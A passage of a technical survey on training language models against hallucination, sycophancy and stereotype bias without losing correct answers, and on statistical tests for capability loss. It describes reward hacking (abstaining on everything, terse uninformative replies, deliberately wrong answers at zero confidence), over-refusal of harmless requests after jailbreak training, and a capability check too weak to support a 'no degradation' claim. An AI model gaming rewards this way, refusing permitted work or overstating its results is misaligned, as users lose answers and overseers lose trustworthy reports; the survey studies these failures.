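The measured benefit is small. On AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable and underspecified questions, Llama's average accuracy was 72.6% with the adjustment and 72.7% without it. The quality of its abstentions, measured by F1, improved on 17 of 31 datasets. This improvement could easily be due to chance, because Pan and colleagues trained each version only once and an adjustment of 0.3 times the standard size made both measures collapse.

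### Binary RAR

The rewards above need an answer key. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compare the response with documents instead. For each training prompt, they collect up to ten web pages in advance. During training, a search over these pages picks the eight passages closest to the model's response, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, looks for contradictions. The binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR) is

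$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the passages do not contradict the response} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A single false statement reduces the reward for the whole response to zero. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. The training uses GRPO and subtracts a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ = 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0.003 for Qwen3-4B. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

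Chen and colleagues tested short answers on PopQA, which asks for facts about named people and things, and on GPQA. They ran each test twice, once inviting the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain and once requiring it to answer, which gives the forced-answer accuracy. All figures are percentages before and after training. For the 8B model, the figures for right answers and abstentions were calculated from its published accuracy on the questions it attempted.

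| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Forced-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, PopQA | 20.4 → 18.0 | 71.2 → 26.8 | 8.4 → 55.2 | 20.2 → 20.6 |
| 8B, GPQA | 48.8 → 44.2 | 50.0 → 28.3 | 1.2 → 27.5 | 48.2 → 48.8 |
| 4B, PopQA | – | 82.2 → 46.6 | – | 16.4 → 16.4 |
| 4B, GPQA | – | 55.1 → 37.3 | – | 44.2 → 42.6 |

These results show more clearly than the TruthRL and KARL results whether a model has lost knowledge or is only withholding it. When it could abstain, the 8B model gave about a tenth fewer right answers than before. When it had to answer, it did as well as before, so it had probably kept most of the answers it now withheld. The evidence for the 4B model is slightly weaker, because its forced-answer accuracy on GPQA fell by 1.6 points. The preservation rate is also unknown, because average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change.

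In long answers, the model mostly dropped incorrect claims. The average number of claims in the 8B model's biographies fell from 30.0 before training to 13.6 afterwards, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Averaged over two tests of long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% for the 8B model and from 66.2% to 37.7% for the 4B model.

Across ten tests of general ability, including forced-answer PopQA and GPQA, the 8B model's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 and the 4B model's fell from 58.7 to 58.2. Binary RAR differed most clearly from other rewards on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers a response. The 8B model's score fell by a relative 1.4% with binary RAR and 22.8% with VeriScore, a continuous reward for the share of claims that documents support. A model can raise that share by making vague or irrelevant claims that are easy to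 support. The difference was smaller for the 4B model, which gained 3% with binary RAR and lost 8% with VeriScore.

Chen and colleagues trained binary RAR with a preservation target, and they also stopped training if a checkpoint scored more than 10% below the original model on any test of general ability. The changes they report for binary RAR on most tests are much smaller than 10%, so the stopping rule alone doesn't explain the good results. But the results come from the same tests used to decide when to stop, so they are not an independent check. The VeriScore model's 22.8% drop exceeded the limit. If the rule applied only to binary RAR, the comparison on AlpacaEval favours binary RAR.

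### Why binary RAR needs its KL term

An abstention always earns 1, but an answer earns 1 only when it is right. The reward alone therefore sets the confidence threshold for answering at 100%, and the best policy in the 100-question example would abstain on every question, so the KL term has to preserve the correct answers.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with probability 0.40, abstains with probability 0.10 and answers wrongly with probability 0.50. At the optimum under a KL penalty, training multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, the value for the correct answer becomes 0.40 × 2.718 = 1.087, the value for abstention becomes 0.272, and the value for the wrong answer stays at 0.50. Dividing each by their sum, 1.859, gives the middle column below.

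| Reply | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.40 | 0.585 | 0.800 |
| Abstain | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.200 |
| Wrong | 0.50 | 0.269 | under 0.001 |

The right answer stays four times as likely as the abstention, because both get a reward of 1. On a question where the reference model is right 1% of the time and abstains 10% of the time, abstention would stay ten times as likely as the right answer. So with a small $\beta$, the model should mostly answer questions that the reference model got right more often than it abstained, and mostly abstain on the rest.

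As with refusals, a small $\beta$ magnifies errors in the reward. If the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, right answers earn 0.99 on average. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value used for the 8B model, the odds then shift toward abstention by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the optimal policy almost always abstains. A real run may not get that far, because GRPO normalises the rewards and training stops after a limited number of steps. But Chen and colleagues did see a related failure in an ablation at $\beta = 0.001$, where the model earned high rewards with very short, uninformative responses and its AlpacaEval score fell. This did not happen at $\beta = 0.003$. Since the 8B model trained successfully at 0.001, the ablation probably used the 4B model.

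A KL penalty may also fail to bring a model back once it has stopped answering, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026). Let $\sigma$ be the probability that the model attempts an answer, and $\sigma_0$ the same probability under the reference model. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the log-odds of answering is

$$\sigma(1-\sigma)\left(\log\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma} - \log\frac{\sigma_0}{1-\sigma_0}\right)$$

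The gradients of the average reward and the KL penalty both contain the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the probability that the model answers. This factor shrinks toward zero as the model stops answering. If the reference model answers 90% of the time, the KL gradient has a size of about 0.067 when $\sigma$ is 1% and 0.009 when $\sigma$ is 0.1%. The penalty therefore pulls the model back toward its old behaviour more weakly as it gets closer to never answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* adds that a penalty on the distance between old and new weights would resist this collapse better than the KL penalty does.

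### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can also give its answer and say how likely it is to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models this way with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with each answer. The reward, as set out in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

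where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far stated probabilities are from what happened. A right answer given with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81.

If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. In the 100-question example, it would answer every question, stating a confidence of 0.9 on 60 and 0.4 on the other 40. It would keep all 70 right answers, and each user could choose which confidence to act on. The drawback is that it would also keep the 30 wrong answers, though 24 of them would be marked as doubtful.

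The form of the confidence term matters. A logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it has no limit on how much a wrong prediction can cost. With that score, an answer that is right with probability 0.4 earns on average

$$0.4 + 0.4\log 0.4 + 0.6\log 0.6 \approx -0.27$$

A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model scores higher by giving one whenever its actual answer is less than about 65% likely to be right.

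*Beyond Binary Rewards* confirmed this on a toy task in which the model had to predict one of several options. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid option with confidence zero, so it was perfectly calibrated but had 0% accuracy. With the Brier score, it reached 34.4% accuracy, and its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about two percentage points on average.

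## Resisting pressure and stereotype while following the evidence

An abstention reward deals with questions that a model can't answer reliably. Training against stereotypes or sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinion whether or not it is right, must instead deal with replies that are correct in one conversation and wrong in another, depending on the evidence. A model should keep its answer when a user disputes it without good reason, but change it when the user points out a real error. When asked which of two people did something, it should name the person if the text identifies them and reply "unknown" otherwise.

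If training rewards only keeping an answer or only changing it, the model can score well with a rule that ignores the evidence. Suppose users dispute 100 of a model's answers, and the model is right in 70 cases and the user in the other 30. The table gives the share of correct final answers on this mix and on a training set that contains only mistaken corrections.

| Policy | Mistaken corrections only | Mixed corrections |
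|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 70% |
| Always accepts the correction | 0% | 30% |
| Weighs the evidence, and judges correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |

On the one-sided training set, the stubborn policy scores ten points higher than the policy that weighs evidence, so training favors stubbornness. An accuracy test on plain questions would not reveal this stubbornness, because nobody disputes the model's answers there. Similarly, a model trained only on texts that leave the question open can earn the full reward by always replying "unknown".

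### Training on the answer given without pressure

A model that agrees with a mistaken user often answers the same question correctly when the user expresses no opinion. Consistency training uses the model's answer to the plain question as the training target for the question with the opinion added. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this method.

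Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which other researchers had introduced earlier, works on the model's outputs. For example, a multiple-choice question might ask which element has the symbol Pu, with polonium as A and plutonium as B. The model first answers the plain question. The trainer then adds "I'm fairly sure it's A" to the prompt and fine-tunes the model to give its original response. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, as in ThinkSafe. It needs no answer key, so it trains the model to keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

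Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduce, works on the model's internal activations while it reads the prompt. It minimises the average of

$$\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x) - h_{\text{ref},t,l}(x) \right\|^2$$

where $x$ is the plain prompt, $\tilde x$ the prompt with the opinion, and $h$ the activations at token $t$ and layer $l$. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because training on every token was unstable. ACT never trains on a response at all. A preliminary test suggested that it could work. When Irpan and colleagues copied the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read the other prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

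The training questions came from three sets of science and reasoning problems. Irpan and colleagues tested on MMLU twice, once unmodified to measure accuracy and once with a wrong answer suggested by the user. "Resisted" in the table is the share of questions on which the model did not choose the suggested answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Resisted: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
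|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

BCT preserved average accuracy. Its only loss was 1.2 points on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the confidence intervals overlap. ACT lost about 2.5 points on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it barely increased Gemini's resistance. When Irpan and colleagues applied ACT to only the later half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, accuracy was 60.0%, one point lower than before training, and the model resisted 60.0% of the suggestions. They rank this result lower because they use a combined score, but a developer who cares most about correct answers might prefer it.

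That combined score also helped preserve accuracy. Irpan and colleagues trained each model at several learning rates and kept the version with the best balance of resistance and accuracy on validation data. This selection happened after training, and it probably excluded runs that had lost more accuracy.

The source of the target responses mattered far more than the choice between BCT and ACT. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and it resisted fewer suggestions. This fits the ThinkSafe experiment in which a Qwen model lost 22.6 points after training on another model's safety data.

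Every suggestion in the training and the test was wrong, so a model could do well by ruling out whatever the user proposes. For a model that is 90% accurate on four-option questions, a random wrong suggestion matches its own answer only about 3% of the time, so this rule would agree with the BCT target on about 97% of examples. A model that followed the rule would also score 100% for resistance and lose no accuracy on plain MMLU, but it would answer incorrectly every time the user was right.

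The results suggest that the models did not learn this rule. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the suggested answer 10.8% of the time. If its ordinary errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, it would have chosen that answer about 3.6% of the time without a suggestion, so it still favored the user's suggestion, though less than before. But the experiments can't show how it treats a user who is right. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much of its prompt, and that their tests were not exhaustive.

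BCT seems to have larger side effects when used to train resistance to jailbreaks. After that training, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4% on MMLU, about five points below its pre-BCT score from the sycophancy experiment. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered also fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

### Scoring the model's own replies

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fixed target responses lead a model to memorise their wording. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the model being trained writes its own response to the prompt with the user's opinion. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain question, then scores each token of that response. Training reduces

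$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

averaged over the model's responses. Suppose that under pressure the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, while the frozen copy gives them 0.05 and 0.95. An "A" then costs log(0.6/0.05) ≈ 2.48 and a "B" costs log(0.4/0.95) ≈ −0.87, so training pushes the model toward "B".

This term is a KL divergence from the reference model, except that the reference model doesn't see the user's opinion. The term therefore pulls the model toward the change the trainer wants instead of resisting it.

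Han and colleagues trained three models on 14,222 pairs of prompts and compared OPCT with supervised training in the style of BCT. They show only in a chart that accuracy on questions with no suggestion hardly changed, but their other figures allow an estimate of that accuracy. Each of the 2,000 test questions has four options and appears three times, once with each wrong option as the suggestion. Han and colleagues report how often the model chose the suggested option and how much of that share was due to the suggestion. The difference is how often the model chose the same option without the suggestion, which is a third of its error rate on questions with no suggestion. For Qwen3-8B before training, the two figures are 16.5% and 10.3%, so the error rate is 3 × 6.2 = 18.6% and accuracy is about 81.4%.

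| Model | Followed the wrong suggestion: before | Supervised | OPCT | Estimated plain accuracy: before | Supervised | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 81.7 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 83.5 |

These estimates support the claim that accuracy was stable, and they show that most of the remaining errors under OPCT were ordinary mistakes. Qwen3-8B chose the suggested option 8.6% of the time, and would have chosen it 6.1% of the time without the suggestion. The estimates leave out replies with no readable answer, and rounding alone could shift them by about 0.3 points.

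The sample responses suggest that sycophantic models often identify the right answer but give a different one. One question, about which of four factors raises the risk of lung cancer, included a claim that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. The supervised Qwen3-8B cited a trial implicating high-dose β-carotene supplements, identified that option as correct, and then chose saturated fat. After OPCT, it chose the supplements.

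Supervised training barely changed gpt-oss-20b's estimated accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but it lowered the model's scores by 15 to 35 points on GPQA, MATH-500 and IFEval, a test of following instructions. OPCT kept these scores within about 7 points of where they started. The results for BCT and ACT rest on MMLU alone, which could miss a loss of this kind.

The cause may lie more in how the model reasons than in what it knows. Han and colleagues found that some supervised examples for gpt-oss-20b contained no reasoning and taught the model to skip it, so they removed those examples. Similar flaws in the remaining data may have caused some of the damage.

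OPCT did not always keep accuracy either. The table gives results after training against jailbreaks, on 100 harmful prompts.

| Model | GPQA: before | BCT | OPCT | MATH-500: before | BCT | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 40.9 | 39.4 | 43.4 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 16.7 | 37.9 | 80.8 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 | 3.5 | 57.6 | 90.6 | 6.8 | 88.4 |

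Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on each test with OPCT, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title. The OPCT objective, like a KL penalty computed only on harmful requests, did not directly protect mathematical ability.

Han and colleagues edited the source data so that every prompt pushed the model toward an incorrect option. The suggestions in BCT and ACT were also all wrong.

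### Rewarding the response to evidence

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) includes users who are right. It distinguishes the mistake of giving in to pressure from that of ignoring the evidence provided. A model that never changes its mind makes only the second mistake.

The 800 training groups cover mathematics, physics, political science and general opinion. Each group has a question, an opinion on it, a passage of evidence for that opinion and a passage of evidence against it. The user in each group always asserts the same opinion, but at one of three levels of authority, from a student to a Nobel laureate. Pairing each level with each passage gives six prompts. The evidence supports the user's opinion in three of them and contradicts it in the other three.

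Before training, the model answers with each passage but no user opinion. These baseline answers become the standard for the rewards, and a separate language model judges whether a new response $y$ entails or contradicts the baseline. GRPO then maximises a weighted sum of five terms:

$$R = \alpha R_q + \beta R_c + \gamma R_p + \varepsilon R_{\text{pos}} - \delta R_g$$

- $R_p$, pressure resistance, is 1 minus the probability that $y$ contradicts the baseline for the same passage.
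- $R_c$, context fidelity, is the probability that the baseline entails $y$.
- $R_{\text{pos}}$, position consistency, applies only when the evidence is against the user. It is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction.
- $R_g$, the agreement penalty, adds 1 for hedging language and the probability that $y$ supports the user's opinion.
- $R_q$, factual correctness, applies only to mathematics and physics, and has the same formula as $R_c$.

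$R_q$ has a misleading name, because it doesn't use a reference answer. If the baseline is wrong, $R_q$ rewards the model for repeating the mistake. When two passages support opposite answers to a mathematics question, at most one of them can support the correct answer, but the reward trains the model to follow whichever passage it was given. That is appropriate only if the question is meant to test reading rather than mathematics.

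The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user. The table gives the total reward for a mathematics or physics question, with each probability set to 0 or 1.

| Response | Evidence supports the user | Evidence contradicts the user |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | α + β + γ − δ | α + β + γ + ε |
| Goes against the evidence | 0 | −ε − δ |
| Takes no position, without hedging words | γ | γ |

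Following the evidence scores α + β + ε higher than taking no position when the user is wrong, but only α + β − δ higher when the user is right, where δ is the penalty for agreeing. If δ exceeded α + β, the best reply to a user who is right would be to take no position. On opinion questions, α moves from $R_q$ to $R_p$, and the margin shrinks to β − δ. Dropping the penalty when the evidence supports the user would fix this problem.

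Mohsin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the baseline answers and then ran GRPO. Fine-tuning alone made Llama-3.1-8B easier to sway. Under the strongest pressure on factual questions, it kept its baseline position 95.3% of the time before fine-tuning, 80.9% after fine-tuning, and 97.1% after GRPO.

The strongest sign that the model could still agree with users comes from splitting the factual prompts by which side the evidence favored. When the evidence supported the user, Llama kept its baseline position 98.4% of the time after training, compared with 97.9% before. When the evidence contradicted the user, the share rose from 95.1% to 97.1%. Training therefore made Llama more resistant to mistaken users without turning it against users who were right.

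Still, the gains are small and the reporting is uneven. In another of the paper's tables, Llama's overall consistency on factual questions falls from 97.1% to 96.9%. The trained model's other scores on factual questions match its scores on opinion questions to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. One of those scores, context faithfulness, roughly doubled, but the paper defines it in two incompatible ways. In the main text, a high score means the response follows the evidence, whereas in the appendix it means the response stays the same whichever passage the model reads.

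Mohsin and colleagues also don't report plain accuracy before or after training, so we don't know whether the models kept their correct answers. On an existing sycophancy test that uses only wrong hints and that the training did not imitate, five models each followed the hint about 16 percentage points less often after training, with rates falling from 69–80% to 53–64%.

### A reward for accuracy and for disagreement

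Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, presented at the EACL conference, do reward the correct answer directly. Their model chooses an action before it replies. It can ask the user for clarification, align with the user or counter the user's claim. With clearer names for the weights, the reward is

$$R = w \cdot \text{correct} - c_{\text{ask}}\, n_{\text{ask}} - c_{\text{counter}}\, n_{\text{counter}} - c_{\text{agree}} \cdot \text{agree}$$

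The first term rewards matching the reference answer, where one exists. The second penalizes each clarifying question. The penalty for countering applies only when the user has given no misleading hint, so the model doesn't learn to argue with everyone. The penalty for agreement applies only when the user has given a hint and the answer matches it.

With $w = 1$, $c_{\text{ask}} = 0.25$ and $c_{\text{agree}} = 0.5$, a model scores 1 if it counters a wrong hint and answers correctly, 0.75 if it asks a clarifying question first, and −0.5 if it adopts the hint.

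The training procedure samples 64 conversations for each question, finds the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and fine-tunes the model on the best conversation that used that sequence. The weights vary between 0 and 1 during training, and the model receives their values as input. Another component learns to predict suitable weights from the user's message, so nobody has to set them by hand after training.

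The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GSM-Symbolic, a set of arithmetic problems. The figures without a hint come from the published differences, which are inconsistent by about a point. The published score of 483.4 for Qwen3-8B with a wrong hint on GSM-Symbolic is a misprint, so that figure also comes from a difference.

| Model and test | No hint, before training | Wrong hint, before | Wrong hint, after |
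|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 61.2 | 44.8 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 76.6 | 62.7 | 78.2 |
| Gemma3-12B, MMLU-Redux | 78.2 | 63.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM-Symbolic | 52.8 | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM-Symbolic | 69.5 | about 49 | 71.4 |
| Gemma3-12B, GSM-Symbolic | 70.3 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

Training recovered all the accuracy lost to the wrong hints, and a little more. On MMLU-Redux, the share of answers that followed the hint fell from 41–50% to 8–12%. The extra accuracy probably comes from the first term of the reward, since training on correct conversations also teaches the model to answer better.

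These figures are limited evidence about preservation for two reasons. Ranaldi and Pucci don't report the trained models' accuracy on questions without a hint, where a loss of accuracy on ordinary questions would appear. It is also unclear which questions the scores cover. The paper describes a set in which two thirds of the questions carry a hint, and these were kept only if the hint had changed the model's answer to the wrong one. On such a set, the untrained model could score at most 33%, well below most of the scores in the table.

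The paper says at one point that a hint may be correct, but its appendix defines only misleading hints and neutral questions. If a hint were correct, the reward would penalize the model for agreeing with it. With $w$ and $c_{\text{agree}}$ both at 1, a model that agreed with the user and was right would receive 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that disagreed and was wrong.

The penalty weights strongly affected how Llama responded to false premises, such as a request that credits a book to the wrong author. When the penalties for asking and agreeing were both zero, Llama's first action was to align with the user 84% of the time. When both were high, it countered the user 84% of the time. Running the same test on true premises would show whether high penalties also make Llama counter users who are right.

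### Stereotypes and the BBQ benchmark

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, includes questions both with and without enough evidence to answer them. Each question comes with a short text about two people, and the possible answers are either person or a version of "unknown". The ambiguous form of the text doesn't settle the question, and the disambiguated form adds a sentence that does, sometimes in line with a stereotype and sometimes against it.

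An item of this kind might begin, "A grandfather and his grandson were trying to order a taxi with an app." The question is who had trouble with the phone. The table also includes two shortcuts a model could learn from one-sided training.

| Added sentence | Correct answer | Always "unknown" | Always against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | Right | Wrong |
| "The grandson couldn't find the right button." | The grandson | Wrong | Right |
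| "The grandfather couldn't find the right button." | The grandfather | Wrong | Wrong |

The correct answer in the last row is the easiest to lose during fine-tuning because it matches the stereotype. A model that has learned to avoid the stereotype will reject that answer even though the text plainly states it.

BBQ's bias score can't detect this loss without the accuracy beside it. For disambiguated texts, the score is

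$$s = 2 \times \frac{\text{answers that match the stereotype}}{\text{answers other than "unknown"}} - 1$$

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no bias. Suppose a model replies "unknown" to 60 of 100 disambiguated questions and answers the other 40 correctly, 20 in line with the stereotype and 20 against it. Its score is 2 × 20/40 − 1 = 0, which is perfect, but its accuracy is 40%. For ambiguous texts, BBQ multiplies the score by the error rate, so a model that always replies "unknown" gets a perfect zero there too.

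Developers can also try to reduce bias with a prompt, such as an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. If the model treats the instruction as a reason to answer "unknown", disambiguated accuracy falls in the same way. But prompting leaves the weights unchanged, and the correct answers return when the developer removes the instruction. The drop therefore shows that models can misinterpret such instructions, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy fine-tuning would lose.

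The BBQ scores that developers publish in system cards measure a model after training is finished. High disambiguated accuracy shows that the model can still use the evidence. To show how safety training changed that ability, a developer would also need the same model's scores from before that training, on both forms of each item.

### A reward for both sides

For both sycophancy and stereotypes, a two-sided reward has to score every combination of evidence and response. "The claim" below means the user's suggestion or the stereotyped answer.

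| Evidence | Accepts the claim | Gives the answer the evidence supports instead | Says the evidence doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | +1 | – | −1 |
| Contradicts the claim | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Doesn't settle the question | −1 | – | +1 |

Any other answer scores −1. In the middle row, the trainer has to compare the model's answer with a reference. The resistance scores for BCT and ACT measure only whether the model avoided the suggestion, and rewarding that alone would give full credit to a different wrong answer.

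The score for answering "unknown" when the evidence settles the question affects how likely a claim must be before a model should accept it, as an abstention reward does. If the evidence either supports the claim or leaves the question open, and a needless "unknown" scores −1, accepting the claim has the higher expected score when support is more than 50% likely. Scoring a needless "unknown" at 0 raises that threshold to 67%. A trainer who wants to keep correct answers on disambiguated texts should therefore penalise a needless "unknown" as heavily as a wrong answer.

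The training data also need prompts from all three rows. If each row supplies a third of the prompts, a model that always accepts the claim, always rejects it or always says "unknown" scores at most −1/3 on average, while one that follows the evidence scores 1. If 90% of the prompts come from the middle row, a model that always rejects the claim can score 0.8, and learning to follow the evidence would add only 0.2.

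SafeSearch applies its safety and correctness rewards to separate prompts. That would not work here, because the model could learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart by subject. Every row should instead use the same question and change only the evidence. For questions the model already answers correctly, the user should be mistaken in one row and right in another. Setting a minimum accuracy for each row would then keep gains with mistaken users from hiding losses with users who are right.

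## Measuring whether correct answers survived

After training with any of these targets, a developer still has to test whether the model's correct answers survived. The usual evidence is a table of average scores before and after training, with the claim that accuracy did not fall significantly, but that claim is much weaker than it sounds.

### Why "no significant drop" proves little

A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if training had changed nothing. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for two models that answer the same questions. It counts only the questions whose result changed. If the two models are equally accurate, each changed question is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the model lost 60 correct answers and gained 50. A fair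 coin tossed 110 times gives 60 or more heads about 20% of the time, so the drop is not significant. But the true drop in accuracy could still be as large as 2.7 percentage points.

Smaller tests are more likely to show no significant drop. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the model loses 13 correct answers and gains 7. Accuracy falls by three points. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large 13% of the time, yet the true loss could be as large as 6.7 points.

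Medical researchers have often mistaken a failure to find a difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of the reports, the only support for equivalence was a test that had failed to find a difference.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten safety problems, including sycophancy, jailbreaks and deception. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The methods also had to preserve capability, so after each attempt a separate program tested the model on 300 MMLU questions, 200 GSM8K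 problems and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests instruction following. The program disqualified the method if the model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the original model's. A method could therefore lower the model's scores and still pass, as long as the intervals overlapped.

Because there were so few questions, the program rejected a method only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten methods that Chen and colleagues selected. But all ten methods lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the method against reward hacking lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points. According to the paper's appendix, the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". It therefore can't support the claim in Anthropic's summary of the study that the agents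 found fixes for all ten problems "without degrading capabilities".

The check was also weaker than it needed to be because it compared two separate intervals and ignored that both models answered the same questions. A 12-point drop on 200 prompts means the model lost 24 more correct answers than it gained. If it lost 42 and gained 18, the probability of a result at least that bad would be below 1% under the coin-toss test, which assumes losses and gains are equally likely.

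### Testing for non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test assumes that the loss is unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, write the two hypotheses as

$$H_0: d \le -\Delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: d > -\Delta$$

where $d$ is the new model's accuracy minus the reference model's and $\Delta$ is the margin, the largest loss the developer will tolerate. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies inside the margin. Let $p$ be the share of questions whose result changed, in either direction, and $\hat\delta$ the share lost minus the share gained. With $N$ questions, a one-sided 95% test requires

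$$\hat\delta + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p - \hat\delta^2}{N}} < \Delta$$

A small test now counts against the developer, because the square root grows as $N$ shrinks.

Suppose 10% of the results change and the losses and gains cancel exactly, so that $\hat\delta = 0$. To bound the loss at one point, the developer needs

$$N > \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.10}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}700$$

Kübler and colleagues give 10% as typical for models that developers have compressed or otherwise made cheaper to run. Safety training may well change more. The table gives the number of questions needed for other cases, again with no observed difference.

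| Tolerated loss | 5% of results change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5,400 | 10,800 | 21,600 |
| 1 point | 1,350 | 2,700 | 5,400 |
| 2 points | 340 | 680 | 1,350 |
| 3 points | 150 | 300 | 600 |

These are minimum sizes. Even if training had no effect on accuracy, a model tested on 2,700 questions would fail about half of the time, because chance would produce an observed loss. To give such a model an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 6,200 questions. Comparing the models question by question reduces the number needed. For two models that are each right half of the time, a test that ignored this pairing would need about 13,500 questions instead of 2,700.

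Many of the tests in this field are far too small to show whether correct answers survived. AIME24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Even if a model's result stayed the same on all 30, the 95% upper bound on the share of correct answers lost across similar problems would be 9.5%. The SAVeR² results average five tests, so one AIME24 problem moves the average by 0.67 points, about as much as the 7B model's total loss. If 10% of results change on MATH-500, the upper bound on the loss is at best 2.3 points. The full MMLU test is much larger, with 14,042 questions. If the NSPO experiments used all of them and 10% of the results changed, Llama's drop of 0.15 points would have an upper bound of about 0.6 points, which is within a one-point margin.

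The developer has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because a near miss might tempt them to widen it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) preregistered a two-point margin for one accuracy comparison and kept it for all later ones. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used a three-point margin on 542 programming tasks to test whether compressed models were good enough. Two model sizes narrowly failed, with adjusted p-values of 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05.

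The margin also has to be larger than the tolerance that the developer used in training. If an accuracy floor allows a one-point loss and the model loses the full point in training, it will pass a test with a one-point margin only 5% of the time. With a half-point tolerance and a one-point margin, the developer would need about 25,000 questions for an 80% chance of passing.

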